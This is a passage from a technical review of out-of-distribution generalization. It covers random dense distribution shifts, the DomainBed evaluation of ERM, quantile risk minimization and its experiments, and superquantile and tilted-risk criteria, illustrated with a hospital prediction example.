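The causal predictor's guarantee requires that shifts leave the mechanism for Y unchanged. *Out-of-distribution generalization under random, dense distributional shifts* (Jeong and Rothenhäusler, 2025) considers shifts that change everything, including that mechanism. Such shifts can arise in replication studies, where research teams follow the same protocol but many small, unintended differences affect every part of the data.

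The model divides a target distribution into m parts of equal probability. For each new domain, it draws an independent positive random weight for every part, multiplies the part's probability by that weight, and rescales the results to sum to one. Each part becomes slightly more or less common than in the target, with no systematic direction.

A limit theorem describes the result when m is large and each domain has many more than m observations. For any quantity with finite variance, the difference between its mean in the new domain and its mean in the target is approximately normal around zero, with variance

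**(κ/m) × (variance of the quantity in the target),**

where κ is the variance of the random weights divided by the square of their mean. The factor κ/m is the same for every quantity, so the shift behaves like sampling error. A hospital with κ/m = 0.01 departs from the target about as much as a random sample of 100 target patients would. More patients from that hospital do not reduce the error, but more hospitals do. If K hospitals have independent shifts of equal strength, weighting them equally minimizes the expected excess risk in the target, which is then proportional to 1/K. Under this model, averaging over domains works for the same reason that averaging over patients does.

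The relation between the inputs and Y shifts too. The theorem implies that the average of Y within a group of patients shifts by a random amount. The variance of this shift is proportional to the variance of Y in the group and inversely proportional to the group's share of the population. This holds even for groups defined by direct causes of Y, so there may be no invariant part of the distribution for a causal method to find. In the three-variable example at s = 1, severity has variance 2 among patients with the same exposure, but 0.67 among patients with the same exposure and the same reading. For narrow groups of equal size, the causal predictor, which uses only exposure, therefore relies on a less stable relation than a predictor that also uses the reading, an effect of severity.

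Jeong and Rothenhäusler support the model with data on gene expression in 44 human tissues from 450 donors, treating each tissue as a domain. They drew 1,000 random pairs of genes and calculated how strongly each pair varied together in each tissue. If shifts are random and dense, the values in two related tissues should lie along a line, because the same covariance describes how all the gene pairs shift together. A straight line explained 71% of the variation for one pair of tissues and 2% for another, which would be expected if the shifts in the second two tissues were nearly unrelated. Differences from the brain cortex, the reference tissue, also closely followed a normal distribution.

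This is good evidence that shifts between tissues affect many relations at once. It does not show that hospitals or cameras differ in the same way, and it concerns correlations between genes, not the errors of a predictor. In the three-variable example, only the noise of one reading changes, and the model does not describe that kind of shift. Jeong and Rothenhäusler expect real shifts to combine a few large changes with many small ones, and leave that case to future work.

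They also show that plain pooling can fail when some training domains are much closer to the target than others. They predicted incomes in other American states from Californian data, then added more and more data from Puerto Rico. When every person had equal weight, the error in Washington State rose steadily. Their method compares occupations in the target state with those in each training domain. In that case it gave the Puerto Rican data almost no weight, which prevented most of the increase in error.

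### ERM on the benchmarks

For several years, the best-known empirical argument for ERM came from *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020). The paper introduced DomainBed, a test suite with seven image datasets and nine training methods, and reported results from 45,900 trained networks. Each network was trained on all domains but one and tested on the one left out. The paper also compared three ways of tuning a method's settings: on held-out images from the training domains, on a training domain set aside for tuning, or on the test domain. Tuning on the test domain is not legitimate, but it indicates how much better tuning might help. The table shows average accuracy in percent for five of the methods. CORAL and MMD are both designed to give image features the same distribution in every domain.

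| Method | Tuned on training domains | Tuned on a left-out domain | Tuned on the test domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 67.0 | 63.8 | 68.9 |
| Group DRO | 65.5 | 61.8 | 68.4 |
| IRM | 66.0 | 62.9 | 69.2 |
| CORAL | 67.2 | 63.9 | 69.1 |
| MMD | 66.8 | 64.7 | 69.4 |

No method beat ERM's average by more than one point. ERM also outperformed the best published results on four of the datasets, which Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz attribute mainly to a larger network, stronger data augmentation and careful tuning. They did not rule out that the other methods could do better. They also questioned whether some of the tasks were realistic, since someone who needs to classify cartoons can label a few.

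The averages hide one large difference. On Colored MNIST, whose domains differ in how a digit's colour relates to its class, IRM reached 70.2% accuracy and ERM 58.5% when both were tuned on the test domain. When tuned on the training domains, they reached 51.8% and 52.0%. IRM could find a much better predictor, but there was no way to identify it using only the training domains.

Later work weakened the conclusion that knowing the domains is of little use. On five of the datasets, Eastwood and colleagues reported 64.6% for CORAL and 63.3% for ERM, a slightly larger gap than before. In *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues raised a more basic problem, which is that the networks had already been trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, some of which resemble the test domains. On OfficeHome, one of the DomainBed datasets,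 retraining only the last layer of such a network gave 67.9% accuracy, while retraining the whole network gave 65.5%. Much of the score therefore came from ImageNet rather than the training domains. When the earlier training used images without labels, retraining the whole network did better, 57.3% to 43.4%. Yu and colleagues recommend pretraining without labels or not at all, and testing each trained model on several domains. The ranking of ten methods changed when they applied these rules. DomainBed still shows that ERM was hard to beat on average under the usual practice of its time, but a near-tie between methods that all start from the same ImageNet features is weak evidence of which learns more from the domains.

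### Failures that a good average can hide

The main objection to the average, as Eastwood and colleagues state it, is that a predictor with good average performance can do poorly on large subsets of the domains. Suppose that four-fifths of hospitals have s = 1 and one-fifth have s = 20. The predictor with the lowest mean risk has weight 0.294 and mean risk 1.41, compared with 2 for the causal predictor, but its risk is 2.73 in the hospitals with s = 20. DomainBed's scores cannot be used to answer this objection, because they are themselves averages over test domains.

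For support, Eastwood and colleagues cite *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur, 2020), which examines why ERM relies on unstable features even when a stable one predicts the outcome perfectly. An animal's shape is enough to tell cows from camels, yet a trained classifier still uses the background. One reason is that training favors small weights, and classifying all the pictures by shape requires larger weights than separating most of them by background and using shape only for the exceptions. Another reason is that the classifier learns any correlation between background and label early in training, and later training removes it extremely slowly. To isolate this second effect, Nagarajan and colleagues copied the pictures in which an added feature agreed with the label until these outnumbered the others ten to one. The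 copies contained no new information, but the network became more vulnerable to changes in that feature.

A defender of the average can accept all of this. In these tasks the background adds no information beyond what the shape provides, so relying on it does not improve the average over domains. The problem is how ERM trains a classifier, and a better training method would improve both the average and the worst case. The objection is stronger in the hospital example, where using the reading lowers the mean risk but raises the risk in a fifth of the hospitals. Even there, fewer than half of the hospitals can do worse with the best predictor on average than with the causal one, whatever the distribution of s, because this happens only where s exceeds twice its mean plus 2.

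Nagarajan and colleagues also deny that DomainBed vindicates ERM, and they attack the assumption behind the criterion. They call a distribution over domains "pointless" when there are only three or four training domains, because so few draws can hardly represent it, and they conclude that one may as well aim for the worst case. But three or four domains do not reveal the set of possible domains either, and the mean of s is easier to estimate than its maximum. Having few domains is therefore a reason for caution about any criterion, and it makes it harder to estimate how bad the worst hospitals are than to estimate the average.

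When there are many domains, one can check how much the risk in individual domains differs from the average. Eastwood and colleagues tested several methods on a molecular dataset with 43,793 test domains. ERM had the lowest mean risk, 0.051. Its risk was at most 0.49 in 99% of the domains, but 16.04 in the worst one. The domains contain fewer than four molecules on average, so chance probably explains part of the worst-case risk.

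## Quantile risk minimization

The predictor with the best average can fail badly in a fifth of the hospitals, and the minimax predictor is less accurate everywhere because it is chosen to protect against hospitals that may never appear. In 2022, Eastwood and colleagues proposed a criterion between the two. The developer picks a share of domains, such as 90%, and looks for the predictor that keeps risk below the lowest possible threshold in that share. Other fields have long used similar criteria. Control engineers often replace a requirement that must hold under every disturbance with one that holds with high probability. Banks describe a portfolio by its value at risk, which is the level that losses will stay within with a stated probability.

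Quantile risk minimization (QRM) assumes a distribution Q over domains, as the average-case criterion does. For a level α between 0 and 1, it chooses a predictor f and a number t to

**minimize t, subject to P(R(f, e) ≤ t) ≥ α, where the domain e is a random draw from Q.**

For a given predictor, the smallest t that satisfies the constraint is the α-quantile of its risk distribution. With α = 0.9, the predictor's risk at a new hospital will be at most t with probability 0.9, provided the training hospitals and the new one are independent draws from Q.

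The developer does not have to describe Q, which would be difficult when hospitals differ in equipment, patients and record keeping at once. The criterion uses only the predictor's risk in each domain, so two hospitals with quite different problems count the same if the predictor has the same risk in both. QRM relies on the training domains for evidence of which shifts are probable, whereas a minimax method requires someone to specify the set of possible shifts.

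### From the median to the worst case

At α = 1 the limit t must hold with probability one, so QRM becomes a worst-case criterion that differs from minimax risk only in ignoring domains of probability zero. Eastwood and colleagues prove that this difference disappears under mild conditions. If the domains form a discrete set, Q must give each of them a positive probability. If they form a continuous range, such as camera rotation angles, the risk must vary continuously with the domain, and Q must give positive probability to every small neighbourhood of domains.

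At α = 0.5 the criterion ranks predictors by their median risk. This matches the average-case criterion if the mean and median risk are equal for every predictor, as they are when risks are distributed symmetrically. In the hospital network of the previous section, however, a few very noisy laboratories pull the mean above the median.

### The price of protection in the hospital example

The three-variable example has a closed-form solution. For any fixed weight b above 0, the risk 2(1 − b)² + b²s rises with s, so the hospital at the α-quantile of the risks is also the hospital at the α-quantile of s. If s_α denotes that quantile, the criterion minimizes 2(1 − b)² + b²s_α, and the solution is

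**b = 2/(2 + s_α).**

This is the minimax weight for noise up to s_α. The two criteria give the same family of predictors but differ in how the developer picks one. For minimax risk, an engineer specifies the most noise a working instrument can produce. For QRM, the developer chooses what share of hospitals to protect and computes the noise limit from the distribution of s.

Suppose again that the logarithm of s is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The quantiles of s at levels 0.5, 0.9 and 0.99 are then 1.00, 3.60 and 10.24.

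| Predictor | Weight b | Mean risk | Median risk | 90% quantile | 99% quantile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| QRM, α = 0.5 | 0.667 | 0.95 | 0.67 | 1.82 | 4.77 |
| Best on average | 0.548 | 0.90 | 0.71 | 1.49 | 3.49 |
| QRM, α = 0.9 | 0.357 | 1.04 | 0.95 | 1.29 | 2.13 |
| QRM, α = 0.99 | 0.163 | 1.44 | 1.43 | 1.50 | 1.67 |
| Causal | 0 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |

Moving from the predictor with the lowest mean risk to the one for α = 0.9 raises the mean risk by 15%, from 0.90 to 1.04. It lowers the risk at the 90% quantile from 1.49 to 1.29 and the risk at the 99% quantile from 3.49 to 2.13. The α = 0.9 predictor has the higher risk wherever s is below 2.4, which is the case at about four in five hospitals.

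The mean risk is much higher at α = 0.99, at 1.44, and nine hospitals in ten would do better with the predictor that is best on average. Most of the benefit goes to the worst few percent of hospitals, so the choice between 0.9 and 0.99 depends on how much harm a failure at those hospitals would do. As α increases further, the weight approaches 0 slowly. It is still 0.083 at α = 0.999, and QRM gives the causal predictor only in the limit as α approaches 1.

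In this network, α = 0.5 is a poor substitute for the average, as the first row of the table shows. The predictor it gives relies more on the laboratory reading than the average-case predictor does, and it is worse in the tail. Setting α = 0.69 reproduces the average-case choice.

Risks beyond the chosen quantile don't affect the QRM objective, so the weight at α = 0.9 would stay at 0.357 even if the noisiest tenth of hospitals became ten times noisier. A superquantile would change, because it averages the risks beyond the quantile.

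### The algorithm

In practice a developer has a limited number of training domains and must estimate the quantile from them. Eastwood and colleagues call their method empirical quantile risk minimization (EQRM). It repeats four steps:

1. Compute the predictor's average loss in each training domain, or on a small batch of examples from each.
2. Estimate the risk distribution from these m numbers. The default method, kernel density estimation, places a bell curve on each training risk and averages the curves. Each curve has width h = (4/(3m))^0.2 × (standard deviation of the training risks).
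3. Find the value q below which a share α of the smoothed distribution lies. The algorithm does this by bisection, which repeatedly halves an interval that contains q.
4. Change the predictor's parameters slightly in the direction that lowers q fastest.

The fourth step uses the gradient of q, which has two parts. The first is a weighted average of the gradients of the domains' risks, with the most weight on the domains whose risks are closest to q. The second comes from the width h, which depends on the spread of the risks. When α is high enough for q to lie above all the training risks, EQRM therefore gives the most weight to the worst training domains and also pushes the risks of all the domains closer together.

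EQRM works much better when it starts from a predictor already trained with ERM. A likely reason is that an untrained network is about equally bad in every domain, so a method that rewards equal risks does little to change it. Eastwood and colleagues also found that EQRM often needs a lower learning rate than other methods after the ERM phase, because its loss and gradients tend to be much larger.

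### Smoothing beyond the largest training risk

Without smoothing, the estimated distribution of risks would end at the largest training risk. With two training hospitals, the quantile at every α above 0.5 would be the larger of the two risks, so the method would be equivalent to Group DRO. Raising α from 0.9 to 0.999 would change nothing. The smoothed distribution's tail extends past the largest training risk, so its quantile keeps growing as α approaches 1.

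The effect is easy to calculate for the two training hospitals used earlier, with s = 0.5 and s = 1.5. For any weight b, the risk is a straight-line function of s, so the smoothed quantile of the risks corresponds to a smoothed quantile of the two values of s. Replacing s_α with this quantile in the closed-form solution gives the weight. The table also includes a simpler version of EQRM, which fits a single normal distribution to the training risks and estimates the quantile as the mean risk plus z times the standard deviation, where z is the α-quantile of the standard normal distribution.

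| Level α | Weight b, no smoothing | Weight b, kernel smoothing | Weight b, normal distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.571 | 0.492 | 0.512 |
| 0.99 | 0.571 | 0.413 | 0.431 |
| 1 − e⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ | 0.571 | 0.061 | 0.058 |

Smoothing lets the developer prepare for hospitals noisier than any in the training data, but the shape of the bell curves determines how much noisier. At levels near 1, a developer with two hospitals learns the spread of the risks from the data and takes everything else about the tail from the normal distribution. The last row uses α = 1 − e⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, a level that appears in the experiments below. Such a level can't be read as the probability that a predictor trained on two hospitals will succeed, and α is better understood there as setting how strongly training favours equal risks.

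The width of the curves also matters, because wider curves give higher predicted risks in new domains. Eastwood and colleagues compared three rules for setting it. Silverman's rule of thumb, which uses the smaller of two measures of spread, worked very well. The default rule given above worked well, and a rule based on the median distance between pairs of risks worked poorly.

*Theoretical Investigations and Practical Enhancements on Tail Task Risk Minimization* (2024) provides some independent support for smoothing from meta-learning, where a model is trained on many small tasks so that it can learn new ones from a few examples. The tasks correspond to domains. For a model trained to fit sine curves, kernel smoothing estimated the risk quantile more accurately than the raw sample did, and its error fell faster as the number of tasks grew.

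### When the method finds the causal predictor

Eastwood and colleagues prove in two stages that EQRM can recover the causal predictor as α approaches 1. First they show that the risks in the training domains become equal. Then they give conditions under which only the causal predictor has equal risks at the lowest possible level.

The version with a single normal distribution makes the first stage short. Suppose that some available predictor has the same risk r in every training domain. Its standard deviation is zero, so its estimated quantile is r at every level. The predictor that EQRM chooses must do at least as well, which means that

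**(mean risk) + z × (standard deviation of the risks) ≤ r.**

Squared error is never negative, so the standard deviation is at most r/z. As α approaches 1, z grows without limit, so the standard deviation must shrink to zero. The chosen predictor's mean risk also cannot exceed r. In the hospital example, the causal predictor gives r = 2.

The proof depends on smoothing because it requires an estimated quantile that grows without limit unless the risks are equal, and the unsmoothed quantile never exceeds the largest training risk. For kernel smoothing, the proof also requires that the width h shrink to zero only if the standard deviation of the risks does. Silverman's rule doesn't meet this condition because one of its two measures of spread is the interquartile range, which is zero whenever more than three quarters of the training domains have the same risk, however high the other risks are.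 Eastwood and colleagues therefore use the default rule when they want the causal predictor.

The second stage assumes that Y is a linear function of the observed inputs plus noise, that the method chooses among linear predictors, and that the loss is squared error. The causal predictor must have the same risk in every domain, and the training domains must differ enough that no other linear predictor has equal risks across them at or below that level.

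In the hospital example, a predictor with weight a on exposure and weight b on the reading has risk (1 − a − b)² + 2(1 − b)² + b²s. Requiring equal risk in two training hospitals with different values of s is enough to force b = 0, and the risk is then lowest at a = 1.

Earlier theorems of this type required an intervention on every input, but Eastwood and colleagues require interventions only on the effects of Y. For example, it is enough that each effect's values shift by a fixed amount in at least one training domain. The other inputs only have to vary enough for a regression to separate their contributions.

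The requirement that the causal predictor's risk stays the same is harder to satisfy. Suppose that s is fixed but the variance v of the outcome's own noise differs between hospitals, so that v replaces the 2 in the risk formula. The risks are then equal only if b = 1, and the lowest of these equal risks is at a = 0. As α approaches 1, EQRM therefore ignores the cause and uses only the reading, which is an effect of the outcome. Eastwood and colleagues accept this result. The causal predictor's risk is v, which may grow without limit, while a predictor that uses only the reading has risk s everywhere. The reading is therefore the better choice for stable predictions, but someone who wants to learn what causes the illness would draw the wrong conclusion. IRM looks for a stable relation instead of equal risks, so it can still find the causal predictor in this case. If v and s vary independently,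 no predictor has equal risks.

The paper wrongly states that when only the variance of X1 changes between domains, EQRM leads to the causal predictor if the reading's noise is larger than the outcome's. In this case, the risk of any predictor whose weights add up to one, including the least-squares predictor, does not change between domains. At s = 4, EQRM would choose the predictor with b = 1/3, which has risk 1.33 in every hospital, over the causal predictor, which has risk 2.00 in every hospital. Differences in patients' exposure are therefore not enough for EQRM to find the causal predictor, and some training hospital must change how it takes the reading.

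### What the convergence bound guarantees

For levels below 1, the developer wants to know whether an estimated quantile can be trusted. Eastwood and colleagues prove a bound that holds, with high probability, for every available predictor at once:

**(true risk quantile at level α − B − ε) ≤ (estimated risk quantile at level α) + τ.**

The term τ covers the error in measuring each domain's risk and shrinks with more examples per domain. ε covers the error from seeing only some of the domains and shrinks as more are seen. B is the largest error that smoothing introduces, and narrower curves reduce it. If EQRM estimates a risk of 1.29 at α = 0.9, the bound guarantees a risk of at most 1.29 + τ in slightly fewer than 90% of hospitals.

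The paper's main text presents the bound in both directions, but the full theorem in its appendix covers only the direction shown here. This direction is the one that matters for a safety claim, because it limits how much worse a predictor can be than estimated.

The usual proofs of convergence do not apply to the quantile because it is not an average over domains. A convergence proof for the quantile relies on smoothing to limit the shapes that an estimated risk distribution can take.

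The bound is far too loose to guide the choice of sample size. The part of its failure probability that depends on the number of domains m is at least 8 exp(−mε²/64). Reducing that part to 5% with ε = 0.1 would require about 32,000 training domains. According to the paper, α has a precise meaning only with many domains, but with few it still controls how cautious the predictor is.

In an appendix to *How Does Distribution Matching Help Domain Generalization* (2024), Dong, Gong and colleagues object that a handful of domains is too few for kernel density estimation. They also point out that the training risks depend on a predictor fitted to them, so they may misrepresent the risks in new domains. This second objection is serious for large neural networks, which can bring every training risk close to zero, as in the tests of Group DRO. The quantile of the training risks is then close to zero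 too. The convergence bound allows for fitting because it holds for all predictors at once, but this requires still more domains.

Dong and colleagues also use a high-probability criterion, but they limit the probability that the average risk over the test domains differs from the average training risk by more than a chosen amount. This criterion requires weaker assumptions about the training domains, which need not be independent of each other. However, because it concerns an average over test domains, it is less informative than a risk quantile about the risk at a single new hospital.

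### Tests on synthetic data

Eastwood and colleagues first tested EQRM on the three-variable example. They generated 1,000 domains with 200,000 observations each and drew s, the standard deviation of the reading's noise, from a log-normal distribution with parameters 0 and 0.5. If the second parameter is a standard deviation, s has the same distribution as in the insurance calculation above.

For each level α, the predictor trained for that level had the lowest true α-quantile of risk. As α approached 1, the weight on X1 approached 1, the weight on X2 approached 0, and the risks clustered around the causal predictor's risk. Estimates of the risk quantile at α = 0.9 became less accurate with fewer domains. The simulation confirms that the algorithm works when its assumptions hold and data are plentiful.

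The second test used Colored MNIST, in which a network must decide whether a handwritten digit is below 5. Colour predicts the answer well in the two training domains, where a red digit belongs to the first class with probability 80% or 90%, but in the test domain that probability is 10%. The digit's shape gives the right answer 75% of the time in all three domains, so a network that ignores colour should do about equally well in each.

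The table shows test accuracy in percent for networks that started from random weights and for those that started from 400 steps of ERM training. V-REx penalizes the variance of the training risks.

| Method | Random start | ERM start |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 27.9 | 27.9 |
| Group DRO | 27.3 | 29.0 |
| IRM | 52.5 | 69.7 |
| V-REx | 55.2 | 71.6 |
| EQRM | 53.4 | 71.4 |

ERM reached 72.1% when trained on grey digits, which have no misleading colour. EQRM initialised with ERM came within one percentage point of this and matched V-REx. Group DRO failed because its guarantee covers only mixtures of the two training domains, and colour predicts the label well in both.

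EQRM needed extreme levels to do this, between 1 − e⁻¹⁰⁰ and 1 − e⁻¹⁰⁰⁰. Standard floating-point arithmetic rounds these levels to 1, so the experimenters used an approximation based on the logarithm of 1 − α. They also chose each method's settings using labelled pictures from the test domain, as is usual for this dataset. The result shows that EQRM can find a stable predictor from two domains, but not that a developer could choose the right level without test data.

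### Camera traps and molecules

iWildCam, with its 48 test cameras, offers a better test of the quantile idea. Eastwood and colleagues trained a network with ERM for 12 epochs and then continued from it with EQRM at five levels. Each training batch contained 32 pictures from eight cameras, or about four pictures per camera. The table shows the risks on the test cameras, with the lowest figure in each column in bold.

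| Method | Mean | Median | 75% quantile | 90% quantile | 99% quantile | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 1.31 | 0.76 | 2.25 | 2.73 | 4.99 | 5.25 |
| CORAL | 1.27 | 0.73 | 2.12 | 2.66 | 4.50 | 4.98 |
| EQRM, α = 0.25 | 2.03 | 2.70 | 3.01 | 3.48 | 5.03 | 5.26 |
| EQRM, α = 0.5 | 1.11 | 0.68 | 1.71 | 2.15 | 4.04 | 4.11 |
| EQRM, α = 0.75 | 1.05 | 0.68 | 1.50 | 2.35 | 4.88 | 5.45 |
| EQRM, α = 0.9 | **0.98** | **0.63** | **1.26** | **1.81** | 4.11 | 4.48 |
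| EQRM, α = 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.64 | 1.30 | 2.00 | **3.44** | **3.55** |

As intended, the EQRM model trained at α = 0.9 had the lowest risk at the 90% quantile, a third below ERM's, and the one trained at α = 0.99 had the lowest risk at the 99% quantile. This pattern did not hold at lower levels, where the α = 0.9 model also had the lowest risk at the median and the 75% quantile. With only 48 cameras, the 90% quantile depends on about five of them and the 99% quantile on one or two.

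More surprisingly, EQRM lowered the mean risk, which ERM is designed to minimize. In the hospital example, protection always raises the mean. The paper suggests that this difference may have arisen because the 48 test cameras are an unrepresentative sample or because they are harder than the training cameras. Some of the gain may also come from the extra training that the EQRM models received after the ERM phase. The published tables contain no ERM model with the same amount of extra training.

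Accuracy improved much less than risk. ERM identified 71.5% of the test pictures correctly, compared with 73.3% for EQRM at α = 0.9 and 71.3% at α = 0.99. The α = 0.99 model had a mean risk a quarter below ERM's but made slightly more mistakes. Unlike accuracy, risk depends on how confident a model is in its wrong answers, so EQRM may have reduced overconfidence more than errors. This is useful if an ecologist uses the model's confidence to decide which pictures to check by hand, but less so if only the species label matters.

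The expected trade-off does appear on MolPCBA, a molecular dataset with 44,930 training domains, where ERM had the lowest mean risk. Only ERM and EQRM can be compared, because the published table lists the same quantiles for IRM and Group DRO as it does on iWildCam, and CORAL's quantiles are too high to be consistent with its mean.

| Method | Mean | 75% quantile | 90% quantile | 99% quantile | Highest |
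|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.051 | 0.060 | 0.13 | 0.49 | 16.04 |
| EQRM, α = 0.5 | 0.052 | 0.059 | 0.13 | 0.48 | 11.33 |
| EQRM, α = 0.9 | 0.052 | 0.059 | 0.12 | 0.47 | 10.81 |
| EQRM, α = 0.99 | 0.053 | 0.055 | 0.11 | 0.46 | 7.16 |

On MolPCBA, EQRM at α = 0.99 had a mean risk 4% higher than ERM's, a 99% quantile 6% lower, and a highest risk less than half as large. The highest risk concerns only one of the 43,793 domains, most of which are very small. Mean precision, the standard measure for this dataset, was practically the same, at 27.3% for ERM and 27.4% for EQRM. EQRM therefore lost little average performance, but it also made little difference outside the extreme tail.

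### DomainBed and a later rerun

Eastwood and colleagues also ran EQRM on five of the DomainBed datasets. Each has four or six domains, too few to compare risk quantiles, so they compared average accuracy. EQRM reached 64.1%, between ERM at 63.3% and CORAL at 64.6%. When they tuned the methods on the test domain, EQRM's lead over ERM shrank to 0.1 points (65.1% against 65.0%). The tuning procedure drew α at random between 0.5 and 0.99 along with the other settings, so α was tuned as a hyperparameter and not chosen to express a tolerance for failure.

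Chen and Seghouane reran EQRM and a dozen other methods as baselines for their new method in *Common Principal Component Networks for Domain Generalization* (2026). They used four of the five datasets, three random seeds, and the same batch size, optimizer and number of training steps for every method. The table compares their accuracies, in percent, with those from 2022.

| Dataset | ERM, 2022 | EQRM, 2022 | ERM, 2026 | EQRM, 2026 |
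|---|---|---|---|---|
| VLCS | 77.5 | 77.8 | 74.5 | 76.0 |
| PACS | 85.5 | 86.5 | 84.1 | 84.0 |
| OfficeHome | 66.5 | 67.5 | 67.1 | 67.4 |
| TerraIncognita | 46.1 | 47.8 | 49.0 | 45.0 |
| Average of the four | 68.9 | 69.9 | 68.7 | 68.1 |

EQRM's lead of one point became a deficit of 0.6 points. The reversal comes entirely from TerraIncognita, another collection of camera-trap pictures, where EQRM fell four points behind ERM. On the other three datasets together, EQRM was still slightly ahead. Shared training settings may also suit EQRM less than ERM, because EQRM often needs a very low learning rate. These results suggest that EQRM has no dependable advantage in average accuracy, which it is not designed to optimize. Chen and Seghouane did not measure risk quantiles, so the evidence that EQRM improves tail performance still comes from the 2022 experiments on iWildCam and MolPCBA.

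### Reporting risk quantiles

Eastwood and colleagues also propose that researchers report quantiles of the risk over test domains, whatever training method they used. They argue that DomainBed's near-ties may hide real differences, because averages alone cannot reveal an improvement in the tail. Their own results partly support this. On iWildCam, the ranking of ERM and IRM depends on the criterion, and on MolPCBA, ERM and EQRM have nearly the same mean but very different worst cases.

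The proposal to evaluate predictors by their risk quantiles is easier to accept than the training method. A developer can compute these quantiles for any finished predictor without smoothing or choosing α in advance. The test domains are not used to fit the predictor, so the objection that its training risks are too optimistic does not apply. The main obstacle is that benchmarks would need many more test domains, since four are useless for estimating quantiles and even 48 give little information about the worst 1%.

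A full risk distribution also lets users start from the risk they can tolerate. Suppose clinicians in the hospital network consider a risk above 1.5 unacceptable. The predictor that is best on average meets this limit in 90% of hospitals, and the α = 0.9 predictor meets it in 95%. The share falls to 91% at α = 0.99, because the extra caution raises the risk in ordinary hospitals almost to the limit. The causal predictor has a risk of 2.00 in every hospital, so it never meets the limit.

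## Superquantiles, tilted risks and variance penalties

A risk quantile does not depend on how high the risks beyond it are. Several other criteria that also lie between the average and the worst case do depend on the size of the worst risks.

### The superquantile

The superquantile at level α is the average of a predictor's risks over the worst 1 − α share of domains. In finance it is called conditional value at risk (CVaR) or expected tail loss. It equals the mean risk at α = 0 and approaches the highest risk as α approaches 1.

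In the hospital network, where the logarithm of s is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the noisiest tenth of hospitals have an average s of 6.42. Since the risk is linear in s, the superquantile at level 0.9 is 2(1 − b)² + 6.42b², and the best weight is b = 2/(2 + 6.42) = 0.238. The quantile criterion gives 0.357 because it uses s = 3.60, the lowest value in that tenth.

| Predictor | Weight b | Mean risk | 90% quantile | Mean risk in the noisiest tenth |
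|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best on average | 0.548 | 0.90 | 1.49 | 2.34 |
| Quantile, α = 0.9 | 0.357 | 1.04 | 1.29 | 1.64 |
| Superquantile, α = 0.9 | 0.238 | 1.26 | 1.37 | 1.52 |
| Superquantile, α = 0.99 | 0.116 | 1.58 | 1.61 | 1.65 |
| Causal | 0 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |

At level 0.9, the superquantile predictor has a 7% lower mean risk than the quantile predictor in the noisiest tenth of hospitals, but a 21% higher mean risk over all hospitals. This is a poor trade-off unless errors in noisy hospitals are especially harmful. A developer could also get almost the same predictor from the quantile criterion at level 0.97. The two criteria differ more in how they respond to a change in the tail. If the noisiest tenth of hospitals became ten times noisier, the superquantile weight would fall from 0.238 to 0.030, while the quantile weight would stay the same.

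The superquantile is also a coherent risk measure, a term from financial mathematics for a score that meets four conditions. Raising the risks never lowers the score. Adding a constant to every risk adds the same constant to the score, and multiplying every risk by a positive number multiplies the score by that number. The score of the sum of two risks is never higher than the sum of their scores.

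The quantile can violate the last condition. Suppose 100 hospitals use one predictor for severity of illness and another for length of stay. Each predictor has a risk of 10 in six hospitals and 0 elsewhere, and the two groups of six do not overlap. At level 0.9, each predictor's risk quantile is 0, but the quantile of their summed risk is 10, because the sum is 10 in twelve hospitals. The superquantile is 6 for each predictor and 10 for the sum, which is less than 6 + 6 = 12.

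The superquantile always satisfies the condition because it is a maximum of weighted averages. Eastwood and colleagues give the standard proof. The superquantile is the highest average risk that can be reached by reweighting the domains without multiplying any domain's probability by more than 1/(1 − α). At α = 0.9, each hospital's weight can increase up to tenfold, so the highest average comes from putting all the weight on the worst tenth. When two risks are combined, the weights that maximize the combined average cannot push either risk's average above its own maximum, so the superquantile of the combination never exceeds the sum of the two superquantiles.

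With m equally weighted training domains, the opponent can put all the weight on a single domain when 1 − α is 1/m or less. The superquantile is then the highest training risk, and minimizing it is the same as Group DRO. With two training hospitals, this happens when α is 0.5 or higher.

The superquantile is easier to minimize than the quantile. For a risk R that varies over domains, it equals

**the minimum over c of: c + (mean of max(R − c, 0)) / (1 − α),**

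and the c that attains the minimum is a quantile at level α. A training algorithm can therefore adjust c and the predictor together. For linear predictors with squared error, this objective is convex, so gradient descent can find its minimum. The quantile is generally neither convex nor smooth.

### Tilted risk

Li, Beirami and colleagues (2020), in *Tilted Empirical Risk Minimization*, developed a criterion with a long history in statistics and optimization. When one applies it to domains, the tilted risk with tilt t is

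**(1/t) × log(mean of exp(t × R)).**

The tilted risk with tilt t approaches the mean risk as t approaches 0 and the highest risk as t goes to infinity. A negative tilt moves the criterion towards the lowest risk, which is useful when the largest losses come from corrupted data.

The gradient of the tilted risk is a weighted average of the domains' gradients, with weights proportional to exp(t × risk). In the network of ten equally important hospitals, nine have s = 1 and one, the noisy hospital, has s = 10. If training starts from b = 2/3, the best weight for the nine, the risk is 0.67 in each of them and 4.67 in the noisy hospital. At t = 1, the noisy hospital gets 86% of the weight in the first step, compared with 10% under the average criterion. As b falls, the risks move closer together, so the weights become less extreme. At the solution, b = 0.367 and the noisy hospital has 27% of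 the weight.

Li and colleagues prove that, for a class of models that includes linear regression, raising t from zero never lowers the solution's average training loss and never raises the maximum or variance of its training losses. For small t, the tilted risk is approximately the mean loss plus t/2 times the variance.

Li, Beirami and colleagues (2023), in *On Tilted Losses in Machine Learning*, also describe the tilted risk in terms of an opponent who reweights the losses. The superquantile's opponent faces a fixed cap on the weights. The tilted risk's opponent can choose any weights but pays a penalty of 1/t times their Kullback–Leibler divergence from the original weights, a standard measure of how different two distributions are. The two criteria are also linked by an inequality. For every positive t, the superquantile at level α is at most

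**(tilted risk) + (1/t) × log(1/(1 − α)).**

In the ten-hospital network, the predictor with b = 0.2 has a superquantile of 1.68 at level 0.9, and the bound at t = 10 is 1.70. Minimizing the tilted risk at that t therefore also limits the superquantile quite tightly.

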